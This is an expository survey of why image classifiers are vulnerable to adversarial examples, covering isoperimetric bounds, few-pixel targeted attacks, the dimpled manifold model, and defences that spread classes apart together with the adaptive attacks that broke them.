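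### Spheres and cubes

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues also did not use a generator in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?* (2018). They assumed that the images of each class are spread over a sphere or a cube with bounded density, and asked how often a random image is either misclassified or within ε of an image that is.

On a sphere of radius 1, the answer for any class whose region covers at most half the surface is a probability of at least

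1 − V √(π/8) exp(−(D − 1)ε²/2),

where V is the class's highest density relative to an even spread over the whole sphere. For a class spread evenly over half of the sphere, V is 2. With D = 3,072, as for CIFAR-10, at least 97% of its images are then wrongly labelled or within 0.05 of an error. At most one class can cover more than half of the sphere, so the theorem applies to at least K − 1 of the K classes.

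In the cube of possible images, the corresponding probability for L2 perturbations is at least

1 − U exp(−2πε²) / (2πε).

U is again the highest density of the class. The formula doesn't contain D, although the cube's diagonal has length √D. For a class spread evenly over half the cube, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.9% of the images. If the attacker may instead change a limited number of colour values by any amount, then by a related theorem, changing 120 of the 3,072 values is enough for at least 96% of the images.

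A tighter version of the cube theorem uses the share of the cube that each class region occupies, so small classes matter. Suppose K classes divide the cube equally, each is spread evenly over its own part, and the classifier labels them all correctly. The result is then the same as in the generator proof, except that every distance is divided by √(2π). The mean L2 distance to another class is at most 0.32 for two classes, 0.19 for ten and 0.11 for 1,000, regardless of D. For comparison, two random images in the CIFAR-10 cube are about 22.6 apart.

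The same numbers hold for L∞, where they are large. A change of 0.11 to every colour value is 28 steps of 1/255, while the usual limit for ImageNet attacks is four steps. The tighter theorem guarantees another class within four steps for 3% of images when there are two classes, 7% when there are ten and 12% when there are 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues remark that the L∞ guarantee is meaningful only when a class region is small. They give ImageNet as a realistic example, because at least one of its 1,000 class regions must occupy no more than a thousandth of the cube.

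### Data that escape the guarantee

Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar colours, so real images occupy a tiny part of the cube and the density U can be enormous. If the colour values of a class stay within half of their range, U is at least 2^D, or about 10^925 for CIFAR-10. The L2 bound then guarantees nothing until ε reaches 18.4, which is no longer a small perturbation.

A classifier can still be vulnerable when the theorem does not guarantee adversarial examples. If several classes together fill that smaller cube evenly, the theorem applies inside it, with all distances halved. Robustness requires gaps between the classes, and later researchers tried to achieve it by spreading the classes apart.

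Shafahi and colleagues also proved that enlarging images doesn't change the fundamental limit on robustness, relative to the images' length as vectors. They replaced each pixel of an MNIST digit with a b × b block of identical pixels. If every classifier is vulnerable at distance ε on the original digits, then every classifier is vulnerable at distance bε on the enlarged ones, with the same probability. The enlarged digit's vector is also b times as long, so the relative distance stays the same. Adversarially trained networks followed this rule for digits of 28 × 28, 56 × 56 and 112 × 112 pixels. Ordinary networks became much easier to fool as the digits grew, which must be a result of their training, since the limit had not changed.

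They then compared MNIST digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels with CIFAR-10. Both datasets have ten classes and almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. A likely reason is that photographs vary in more ways than digits, so their distribution has a lower density.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, made a similar comparison using three datasets, each with 11 classes and the same image size. In the first, the classes were photo-editing styles, so two images from different classes could be nearly identical. The second had ImageNet objects as classes, and the third had noise images in 11 separate bands of brightness. Robustness rose with the distance between classes relative to the distance within them, so it was lowest for the styles and highest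 for the bands. The attack, the single-step fast gradient sign method, was weak, but the differences cannot come from D or K because both were the same for all three datasets.

A gap between the classes does not guarantee that training will place the boundary far from both. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained networks to tell apart two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018). A boundary halfway between the spheres would make no errors. One network made no errors on 20 million random points, but an attack that stayed on the inner sphere found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

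The isoperimetric inequality for the sphere explains this result. If a network mislabels even a small share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to an error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√D, and the trained networks came close to that limit. On MNIST, by contrast, a network could become much more robust without becoming more accurate. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set that contained 1% of the digits and lay at an average distance of 6.59 from a digit, while a real network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3.

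*Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) instead fixes the input and makes the network random. Convolutional networks apply the same weights at every position of the input. Rotating the values at each position is equivalent to choosing different random weights, so an isoperimetric inequality for rotations shows that a small rotation probably changes the sign of the output. The result covers only two classes and is useful only when each position holds many values, whereas a photograph has three colour values per pixel.

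### Ambiguous images and chosen targets

Shafahi and colleagues note that their guarantees would not cover a classifier that can answer "don't know" for unfamiliar images, because the regions it does label could be very small. An attacker could no longer be sure of causing a wrong label, but could still push an image into the "don't know" region, which may be harmful if the classifier controls a vehicle or a security gate.

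Another weakness of the generator proof is that it counts every change of label, including correct ones. A smooth generator that produces both cats and dogs also produces images in between, and the label has to change somewhere among them. Fawzi and colleagues acknowledge that their limit applies to human vision too. They argue that if small perturbations can't fool people, then natural images do not come from a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space. The limit would then not apply to natural images, because it assumes such a generator.

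All of these guarantees concern untargeted attacks. Step 2 of the generator proof starts from the union of all the other classes, which grows with K. For a targeted attack, the proof would have to start from the chosen class alone, whose probability of 1/K shrinks as classes are added. To cover half of all images, that class may have to expand by a latent distance of 1.28 for ten classes, 3.09 for 1,000 and 4.11 for 50,000. With 1,000 classes, at least half of all images lie within 0.20 of some other class. The inequality therefore gives a targeted attacker a weaker guarantee as K grows. It does not prove that an attacker can't reach a chosen class, and work in 2019 argued that changing a few inputs is enough to reach any class.

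### Experiments that vary the number of classes

The theorems predict that robustness falls as the number of classes rises, and the simplest test is to add classes to a dataset. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) did this for MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10 and reports a clear fall on all three, with some random variation. Li and colleagues trained nine networks on MNIST, starting with the digits 0 and 1 and adding one digit at a time. Robustness fell, even when they kept the total number of training images at 10,000.

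In both tests, the images change along with K, so neither isolates the effect of K. The digits 0 and 1 look very different, but the digits added later form pairs that are easier to confuse, such as 4 and 9, so a network trained on all ten has harder images to classify as well as more labels.

Comparing the RobustBench leaders for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 raises the same difficulty. The attack succeeds on about 20% of the images that the CIFAR-10 network labelled correctly and about 40% of those that the CIFAR-100 network did. But the CIFAR-100 network also has to separate similar classes, such as oak and maple trees, and it was trained on fewer images of each class. The isoperimetric limit on distance falls by only 28% between ten and 100 equal classes, though this doesn't translate directly into a loss of accuracy.

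Qian and colleagues avoided the problem by changing only the training labels. They used 20 random orders of the CIFAR-10 classes, so the decline in robustness they found does not depend on a few difficult classes. Without adversarial training, extra labels slightly improved accuracy on unaltered images. Finer labels therefore seem to contain useful information, but in adversarial training their harm to robustness outweighed this benefit.

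They then replaced one ten-label network with ten networks that each recognise a single class, and took the class with the highest score. With ResNet-18, a common architecture, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.5% to 63.5% for L2 perturbations of 0.5, and from 43.2% to 44.4% for L∞ perturbations of 8/255. These gains are small, and the combined classifier has about ten times as many parameters.

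*Feature Averaging*, which found that networks trained with ten labels resisted attacks better than those trained with two, also offers a theory of why finer labels might help. It assumes that the inputs form k clusters in perpendicular directions, each about √D from the origin, and that each of two classes contains several clusters. A small network trained with two labels learns the average direction of each class's clusters, so a perturbation of order √(D/k) against that average changes the label. A network trained to identify each input's cluster learns a separate direction for each one. When its answers are regrouped into the two classes, they withstand perturbations of order √D, which is larger by a factor of √k, or about three with ten clusters.

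This result is consistent with the isoperimetric theorems because the clusters have wide gaps between them, so the data are concentrated in the way that the theorems' guarantee doesn't cover, and because the comparison counts only changes between the two original classes. The theory requires D to be vastly larger than k. Finer labels are also not enough on their own. The paper constructs a network that classifies every cluster correctly and is still as fragile as the one trained with two labels, although ordinary training doesn't find it. Qian and colleagues may have seen no such benefit partly because adversarial training already discourages a network from relying on fragile averages, which leaves finer labels less to correct. This doesn't explain why robustness fell.

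*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) calculates the best robust accuracy that any classifier could achieve on a given set of images, which can help separate the data's contribution from that of training. The method takes the set of all allowed perturbed versions of each image. If these sets overlap for images from different classes, no classifier can be right on all of those images under every allowed perturbation.

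Suppose three equally likely images come from three different classes. If the surroundings of each pair overlap but no point lies in all three, a classifier that guesses between the two candidates at each overlap achieves a robust accuracy of 1/2. If all three surroundings share a point, the best possible robust accuracy is 1/3, and for K equally likely images from K classes whose surroundings share a point, it is 1/K. Extra classes can therefore lower the best possible robust accuracy, but only where their images are close enough for the surroundings to overlap.

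Dai and colleagues found that, on standard datasets with many classes, adversarially trained networks fell much further short of this ceiling than networks in earlier two-class studies. The way networks are trained therefore seems to cause much of the loss in robustness as classes are added, since the images themselves would allow a more robust classifier.

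## 2019: reaching any chosen class by changing a few inputs

The isoperimetric proofs guarantee that some other class is near, but in practice an attacker can usually choose which one. Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) tried to explain why in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They open with a photograph of a tabby cat that, after a slight change, is classified as "guacamole" with 99% confidence. If this works for every pair of classes, each image must lie close to the regions of all K − 1 other classes, as if the regions were intertwined like a fractal.

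Their answer uses the L0 norm, so each changed coordinate can move by any amount.

### Twenty hyperplanes and a million cells

They began with a simpler kind of classifier, which uses hyperplanes to divide the input space into cells and gives each cell a label. A hyperplane is a flat surface with D − 1 dimensions that cuts the D-dimensional input space in two. Twenty hyperplanes can divide a space of at least 20 dimensions into 2^20 cells, or about a million. Each cell has a code of twenty plus and minus signs that show which side of each hyperplane it is on.

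The sign for each hyperplane comes from a linear expression in the D coordinates. Changing one coordinate shifts each of the twenty expressions by the size of the change times the coordinate's weight in that expression. These twenty weights form the coordinate's column. If some combination of two columns has exactly the signs of the target cell's code, the attacker can change those two coordinates in the same proportions, by larger and larger amounts, until the added amounts outweigh the starting values. All twenty signs then match the code, so the point is in the target cell. Shamir and colleagues proved that this works from any starting point and for any number of coordinates.

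Each of the D columns can produce only its own sign pattern and the opposite one, so reaching most of the million cells by changing one coordinate requires D to be around a million.

Combining two columns gives many more patterns. The combinations form a plane, and as a direction turns full circle in this plane, each of the twenty expressions changes sign twice. The 40 sign changes divide the circle into 40 arcs, each with its own pattern. This step is also proved. With D = 250 there are 31,125 pairs of coordinates, which give 1,245,000 patterns in total, slightly more than the number of cells.

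The last step assumes that all these patterns are independent random draws, in which case they would cover about 70% of the cells. But pairs that share a column overlap, because each produces that column's own pattern and often similar ones. Shamir and colleagues could not prove a bound that allows for the overlap, so they tested random columns by computer. At D = 250, changing two coordinates reached about 35% of the cells, and the share rose quickly towards 100% as D grew. Two changes therefore start to reach a large share of the cells at the often-quoted threshold of 250, and reach nearly all of them only at larger D. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 picture, the pairs produce about 180 patterns per cell, so they can reach nearly every cell even if many patterns overlap.

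With h hyperplanes and c changed coordinates, the same assumption gives a threshold of roughly

D > 2^(h/c) / h^((c−1)/c).

If every cell is a separate class, the number of hyperplanes h equals the number of output bits, log₂ K for K classes, so the attack gets harder only slowly as classes are added. Ten hyperplanes are enough for 1,000 classes. They give 1,024 patterns, far fewer than the 150,528 columns for an ImageNet picture, so changing one coordinate would usually be enough to reach any class.

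This describes typical random hyperplanes. Shamir and colleagues also give a worst case, in which every coordinate is below 1 in one cell and above 2 in another. An attacker moving between these cells has to change every coordinate, although defining the cells takes two hyperplanes per coordinate.

### Following a path of scores

Image classifiers use K scores instead of sign codes. In networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, these scores are piecewise linear functions of the input. Shamir and colleagues attack such a network as follows.

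1. Take the image x and any input y that has the target label. The two can differ in every coordinate.
2. Move in a straight line from x to y and record the K scores along the way. They trace a path made of straight segments in K-dimensional space.
3. Go back to x. Pick K coordinates that may change and freeze the other D − K.
4. Near x, a K × K matrix gives the effect of the free coordinates on the scores. Invert it to find the change that moves the scores along the recorded path.
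5. Continue until the path bends or a ReLU unit switches on or off. Then compute the new matrix and repeat.

If the procedure reaches the end of the path, the resulting input has exactly the same scores as y but differs from x in at most K coordinates. The procedure may take thousands of steps, but the L0 norm counts each changed coordinate only once, no matter how many times it changes. The argument fails under the L2 norm because many tiny steps can add up to a large perturbation.

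A case with two classes and four inputs between 0 and 1 shows the calculation. Let the scores be

s₁ = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and s₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 4x₄.

The input x = (1, 1, 1, 0) has scores s₁ = 3 and s₂ = 0, so it belongs to class 1. The input y = (1, 0, 0, 1) has scores s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 5, so it belongs to class 2. Giving x the same scores as y means lowering s₁ by 2 and raising s₂ by 5. If only the first two coordinates of x may change, the only solution is to add 1.5 to x₁ and subtract 3.5 from x₂. The result, (2.5, −2.5, 1, 0), belongs to class 2 and keeps the last two coordinates of x.

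However, two of its values lie outside the allowed range, so it is not a valid image. The attacker also did more than necessary, because the label changes once s₂ exceeds s₁. Raising x₄ alone from 0 to just above 0.75 is enough, and that value is within the allowed range.

### Where the path can break off

One way the procedure can fail is if the matrix has no inverse. Shamir and colleagues consider this extremely unlikely because a random matrix is almost always invertible, but a network's matrices are not random. If some layer has fewer than K active units, the K scores cannot all move independently, and no choice of coordinates gives an invertible matrix.

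The path can also reflect, for example when the attacker needs to lower a score that depends on a free coordinate u through |u|. Lowering u from 1 to 0 lowers the score, but lowering u further raises it. Shamir and colleagues get past these points by freeing one more coordinate, which gives the attacker a choice of directions, so their final figure is K + 1 rather than K.

Finally, the steps can keep getting shorter and converge before the end of the path. Shamir and colleagues left open whether this can always be avoided, so the claim that K + 1 coordinates suffice is unproven. A variation on their worst case shows that the claim can't hold for every piecewise linear network. Suppose the lead of class 1 over class 2 is the largest of the D numbers 1 − xᵢ. Starting from an input of all zeros, the attacker has to raise every coordinate to at least 1 to remove this lead, although there are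 only two classes. This example violates the argument's assumptions, because its matrices have no inverse, but it shows that the claim can fail without them.

The experimental evidence comes from one small test. Shamir and colleagues trained a network with a single hidden layer of 256 units on MNIST, to 95.72% accuracy. They allowed only the 11 pixels that vary most across the training images to change, and ran a randomised version of the procedure 1,000 times. Many runs failed, but the successful ones changed an image of a 7 so that its ten scores matched those of each of the other digits in turn. When the target was a 3, every score matched to two decimal places.

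They found no solution with ten pixels. This agrees with the K + 1 figure, but only for an attack that has to match all ten scores. It doesn't show that 11 pixels are necessary to change a label. The same paper cites an experiment in which changing a single pixel misled a network on most CIFAR-10 test images, although that attack was untargeted.

### What K + 1 means for large K

The table applies the K + 1 figure to several datasets.

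| Dataset | K + 1 | D | Share of coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11 | 784 | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 11 | 3,072 | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 101 | 3,072 | 3.3% |
| ImageNet | 1,001 | 150,528 | 0.7% |
| ImageNet-21k | about 21,000 | 150,528 | 14% |

The few-coordinates argument predicts that changing 1,001 colour values is enough to reach any of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. That is 334 pixels, or a patch about 18 pixels wide. The patch covers a small part of the picture, but the perturbation can be large in the L2 norm. If each value can change by up to 1, the norm can reach 31.6, about 80 times the median of 0.40 that Brendel and colleagues measured for targeted attacks on ImageNet. The argument therefore doesn't explain the faint, spread-out perturbations that made adversarial examples famous.

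The figure also becomes less useful as K grows. Once K + 1 reaches D, the attacker may change every coordinate and can reach any class by replacing x with y, so the argument no longer shows that the adversarial example is close to x. Language models, whose outputs can outnumber the dimensions of an activation vector, fall into this range.

Both problems arise partly from matching every score. In a linear classifier with random weights, increasing one coordinate far enough gives the highest score to the class with the largest weight for that coordinate, and decreasing it far enough gives the highest score to the class with the smallest weight. An ImageNet picture has 150,528 coordinates, so each of 1,000 classes has the largest or smallest weight for about 300 of them, and changing any one of those 300 far enough is enough to reach that class.

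Matching may also require fewer coordinates than K suggests. If a layer has fewer units than there are classes, the attacker can match the values at that layer instead, and all later values will match too. The number of coordinates needed then depends on the width of the narrowest layer. ResNet-50, a common image network, has 2,048 units before its scores, so with 21,000 classes the same argument would need about 2,049 coordinates, or 1.4% of the image.

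### The size of each change

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, criticise the lack of a limit on the size of each change. They consider a linear classifier whose inputs lie between −1 and 1, whose weights are at most 1/√D, and whose score for an input is at least 1. To change the sign of the score with a fixed number of coordinates, an attacker must move at least one of them by an amount of order √D. For an ImageNet-sized input, an attacker who changes one coordinate must move it by at least 388, but the allowed range is 2 wide. An attacker who stays within the range must change at least 194 coordinates. That is about a thousandth of the total, but the number required grows with √D and does not depend on K.

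Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't apply directly to images, whose pixel values are bounded. They suggest changing more coordinates by smaller amounts but don't work out the trade-off.

Daniely and Schacham, who credit the 2019 paper as their inspiration, proved a result for the L2 norm. In random ReLU networks whose layers get narrower, most inputs have an adversarial perturbation of about 1/√D of the input's length, up to a logarithmic factor, and following the gradient finds it. They also trained networks to tell even from odd MNIST digits, with images scaled to a length of 28, and most of the adversarial examples they found were within a few units of the original image. The theorems that followed, up to Daniely's on convolutional networks, also use the L2 norm and a single output whose sign gives one of two classes. These theorems explain small perturbations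 better than the few-coordinates argument does, but they don't show that a chosen class among many can be reached.

Shamir and colleagues expect adversarial examples that change only a few coordinates to remain after adversarial training, because it changes neither the number of classes nor the piecewise linear form of the scores. They suggest that median filters, which replace each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, may work as a defence because such filters are usually discontinuous. But a median is continuous and piecewise linear. A better reason to expect some protection is that once an isolated pixel is extreme, making it more extreme doesn't change the median, so it has no effect on the scores.

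### The dimpled manifold

It was an open question in 2019 whether a similar explanation exists for L2. *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) proposed one based on where natural images lie. Photographs lie, at least approximately, on a manifold, which is a surface with far fewer than D dimensions.

This surface can be pictured as a horizontal sheet halfway up a cube, with images of cats and guacamole arranged on it like the squares of a chessboard. When Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel trained a small network on such data, the decision boundary lay almost flat along the sheet, dipping slightly below one class and rising slightly above the other. It did not form the vertical walls between squares that one might expect. An image of a cat is then far from any image of guacamole, but a tiny step down takes it across the boundary.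 The perturbation looks like noise because it points away from the sheet rather than towards real images of guacamole.

They describe training as two phases. In the first, which they call clinging, the boundary moves close to the sheet. It then develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In a ten-class CIFAR-10 network, the average distance from test images to the boundary did fall during the first few passes through the training data, and then fluctuated.

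The account also offers an explanation of a surprising experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They altered images of each class until a network mislabelled them, then trained a second network on the altered images with the wrong labels. The second network still labelled ordinary images fairly well. In the dimpled picture, an altered cat image labelled "guacamole" lies below the sheet, so the new boundary must pass between it and the sheet, which leaves the original cat image above the boundary, on the side labelled "cat".

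For more than two classes, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel suggest that each pair of classes has its own boundary near the sheet, with its own nearly perpendicular "up" direction. This would answer the 2019 question, because an image could be close to every other class, each in a different direction. They estimate that the sheet for ImageNet has 3,584 dimensions, which leaves about 147,000 others, more than enough for 999 such directions. But the paper analyzes only two classes and doesn't measure the angles between these boundaries.

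### Are the perturbations really perpendicular?

To test the account on real images, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel estimated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* reports the average L2 length of perturbations that could move in any direction, only along the estimated surface, or only perpendicular to it. Perpendicular perturbations were at most 4% longer than unrestricted ones, while those along the surface were four to six times as long.

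This is weaker support than it looks, because the surface has only m dimensions, far fewer than D. An attacker confined to it therefore has far fewer directions to choose from. The last column of the table shows the extra length expected for m random directions, calculated with the √(D/m) rule of Fawzi and colleagues.

| Dataset | Dimensions of surface | D | Extra length along surface | Expected for random directions |
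|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 | 784 | 3.6 times | 7.0 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 3,072 | 6.2 times | 4.9 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 | 150,528 | 5.7 times | 6.5 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where attacking along the surface was harder than attacking along random directions. The paper's direct measurements of angles agree with this, since adversarial perturbations on MNIST and ImageNet were less perpendicular to the surface than random vectors. Most perturbations point off the surface, but so do most directions, and the networks are not generally more vulnerable in those directions.

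The estimated surface is also crude. The reconstructed ImageNet images were on average 38.8 away from the originals, while the average adversarial perturbation was 0.149. The mean squared error reported for the same autoencoder implies a distance of only about 4, but even that is far too large to locate the surface to within the size of a perturbation.

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, avoided the autoencoder. They attacked a CIFAR-10 network using either the 500 directions in which the images of a class vary most or the 500 in which they vary least. Accuracy fell from 92% to 12% with the first set and to 22% with the second. Flat sets of directions only roughly approximate a curved surface, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable mainly to changes that move images off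 that surface.

Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Classification*, measured how much random noise an image can take before fewer than 70% of its noisy copies keep its label. For VGG16, an ImageNet network, this limit averaged 0.0146 for photographs of goldfinches and 0.0011 for adversarial images made from them to reach various chosen classes. Along a straight line from a photograph to its adversarial version, the limit dropped sharply at the decision boundary. If the boundary were flat there, points equally far from it on either side would tolerate about the same noise, so it probably curves around the adversarial image. This doesn't fit easily with the dimpled account, in which an adversarial image enters a half-space of inputs with the wrong label.

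One part of the account has a proof, though with a different cause. *The Dimpled Manifold Model* holds that networks develop steep gradients perpendicular to the surface because these make training easier. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) considers training data that lie exactly in a flat subspace. Training then changes the first layer's weights only along that subspace. The perpendicular parts of the weights keep their random starting values, which are enough to create small adversarial perturbations off the subspace. Smaller starting weights or a penalty on large weights reduce the effect. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* also attributes vulnerability to incomplete training, arguing that gradient descent learns slowly in directions where the images vary little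 and that a network stays vulnerable if it needs those directions to separate the classes.

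## 2018 to 2022: attempts to gain robustness by spreading the classes apart

The isoperimetric proofs guarantee nearby errors only for data that fill their space without wide gaps between the classes. If images of different classes lie far apart, small perturbations can't move an image across a boundary through the middle of the gap, however many classes there are. Between 2018 and 2022, researchers measured these gaps in real datasets. Several groups also tried to build gaps into the network by giving the classes outputs that are far apart.

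### Gaps between the classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched four datasets for the closest pairs of training images with different labels. A boundary midway between two images is half their distance from each, so the table compares half the smallest distance with the perturbation size the researchers considered typical for attacks. All figures are in the L∞ norm.

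| Dataset | Smallest distance between classes | Half of it | Typical attack limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.047 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.090 | 0.005 |

In every dataset, half the gap is larger than the attack limit. It is 1.5 times the limit for SVHN and 18 times the limit for Restricted ImageNet, which uses only some of the ImageNet classes. These figures exclude a few duplicate or very noisy images.

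Yang and colleagues proved that such gaps are enough for a robust classifier to exist. Suppose any two images of different classes, including images not yet taken, are at least 2r apart, and the classifier gives every input the label of the nearest class. An image that moves by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label stays the same. The proof works for any K, D and norm.

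The number of classes can still affect the gap, because two similar photographs of dogs count as a pair from different classes once their breeds have separate labels. Yang and colleagues did not measure the full ImageNet, whose 130 canine classes would make it a harder test.

The proof also assumes that the classifier knows where each class lies, while a real network has only a finite set of examples. In the paper's experiments, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood a ten-step attack on 93% of the training images but only 44% of the test images. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to improve performance on new data, raised the robust accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 48.6% to 52.3%. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proves that robustness can require far more data even for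 linear classifiers on two well-separated classes. The number of examples needed for robust accuracy grows in proportion to D, while the number needed for ordinary accuracy does not depend on D.

### Empty dimensions around the data

*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) attributes part of the difficulty to the codimension of the data. If the images of a class lie on an m-dimensional surface in the D-dimensional input space, the codimension is D − m. A robust classifier has to be right on the surface and everywhere within ε of it, and this surrounding region has all D dimensions even when m is small.

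Adversarial training trains the network on balls of radius ε around the training images, and these balls can miss nearly all of the tube. If the surface is flat and two-dimensional, and the training points form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover the surface, the balls fill at most π/D of the tube by the paper's formula, or 0.1% when D is 3,072.

A network may still generalise correctly to the rest of the tube, so Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested this. They placed two classes on parallel planes a distance of 2 apart and trained a network against L2 perturbations of length 1. With 450 training points, attacks shorter than 1 still succeeded, and the length needed shrank as they added empty dimensions. Using 6,498 points helped, but the network remained less robust than a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point and made no errors with 450.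 K and the gap stayed the same throughout. But the planes also stayed two-dimensional, so D and the codimension rose together and the experiment can't separate their effects.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers are not a general solution. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack for a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST, and it fooled that classifier on images that an adversarially trained network still labelled correctly.

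They also measured the direction of adversarial perturbations for two classes on concentric circles, again with added empty dimensions. The table gives the share of perturbations within 10° of perpendicular to the circle. The last column gives the share calculated for random directions.

| Codimension | Adversarial perturbations | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 11% |
| 10 | 97% | 41% |
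| 100 | 96% | 92% |
| 500 | 93% | over 99.9% |

When there are few empty dimensions, the perturbations clearly tend to point into them. With 500 empty dimensions (a codimension of 500), the perturbations point off the surface slightly less consistently than noise does. The same was true on MNIST and ImageNet in the tests of the dimpled manifold model.

The width of a gap also depends on the norm. For two classes on concentric spheres, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell proved that the best boundary against L∞ perturbations is only about 1/√D as far from the inner sphere in L2 as a better-placed boundary would be. The L∞ gaps in the first table therefore do not guarantee equal protection against L2 attacks.

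The noise images that gave Li and colleagues their most robust network fall into 11 bands of brightness, each about 24 steps wide on the usual 256-step scale. To fool a classifier that classifies images by their average brightness, an attacker has to shift every colour value by about 12 steps. When Li and colleagues let the bands overlap, robustness fell as the overlap grew, even though the number of classes stayed at 11.

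### Equally spaced class vectors

A designer can choose how the network represents the classes, although the distances between the images themselves are fixed. Before computing its K scores, an image network reduces the input to a list of p features, where p is usually much smaller than D. Each class has a vector of p numbers, and the class's score measures how well the features match that vector.

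There is a limit to how far apart the vectors can spread. The sum of K vectors of length 1 has a squared length equal to K plus the cosines of the angles between all K(K − 1) ordered pairs. A squared length can't be negative, so the average cosine is at least −1/(K − 1), and the largest cosine can't be below the average. The best arrangement therefore has a cosine of exactly −1/(K − 1) for every pair. The tips of three such vectors form an equilateral triangle, and the tips of four form a regular tetrahedron. The arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions, so it exists only if K is at most p + 1, where p is the number of features. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which is enough for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet but not for the 21,000 of ImageNet-21k.

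The advantage of equal spacing also shrinks as the number of classes grows. Two equally spaced vectors are √(2K/(K − 1)) apart, while perpendicular vectors are √2 apart. The equally spaced vectors are therefore 5% farther apart for ten classes, but only 0.05% farther apart for 1,000.

Pang, Du and Zhu (2018), in *Max-Mahalanobis Linear Discriminant Analysis Networks*, used this arrangement in a classifier. Before training, they fixed one vector of length 10 for each class, with the vectors equally spaced, and then trained the network to place each class's features near its vector. If the features follow a normal distribution around that vector, their average distance to the boundary with another class is about half the distance between the two classes' vectors.

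On CIFAR-10, with an L∞ limit of 0.04, their network kept 91.2% accuracy against an untargeted attack that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to 5.5%. But a targeted attack of the same size cut their network's accuracy to 70.0%. With a limit of 0.20, accuracy was 89.7% under the untargeted attack and 31.2% under the targeted one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so the untargeted attack must have missed many adversarial examples. A slower attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation, fooled the network almost every time. It needed a typical change of 2.8 brightness steps per colour value, compared with 0.67 for the ordinary network.

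Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Softmax Cross-Entropy Loss for Adversarial Robustness*, kept the same vectors but trained the network to minimise the squared distance between an image's features and its class vector. They also adapted their attacks to this loss. Under a 50-step untargeted attack with a limit of 8/255, they reported 24.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.6% for ordinary training. With randomly chosen vectors of the same length, accuracy was 18.4%, so about six points of the apparent gain came from the ideal spacing and the rest from drawing each class's features together.

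### What stronger attacks found

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) argues that defences should be tested against adaptive attacks. The attacker designs these after the defence is complete, with full knowledge of how it works, and is bound only by the agreed limit on perturbations.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) adapted attacks to thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one, including the 2019 network with equally spaced vectors. Standard attacks follow the gradient of a loss computed from the class scores. In this network, the highest score was usually near 0 and the others near −200, which made that loss hard to optimise. Tramèr and colleagues instead took each wrong class in turn and moved the image so that its features approached that class's vector. This reduced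 the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% with a perturbation limit of 0.031.

Pang and colleagues had already tried a targeted attack with almost the same loss and still measured 26.6%. Trying all nine wrong classes probably explains part of the difference. A thorough test takes more computation when there are more classes, since an attacker on ImageNet would have 999 wrong classes to try. A defence may then look more robust because the tester tried fewer of them.

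Tramèr and colleagues also broke a defence by Verma and Swami (2019) based on error-correcting codes, which engineers use to recover messages sent over noisy channels. Each class gets a codeword of M bits, and M networks each predict one bit. The classifier outputs the class whose codeword is closest to the predictions. Four bits are enough to tell ten classes apart, and extra bits protect against errors in individual predictions. For example, if any two codewords differ in at least five places, the classifier still finds the right class when two bits are wrong.

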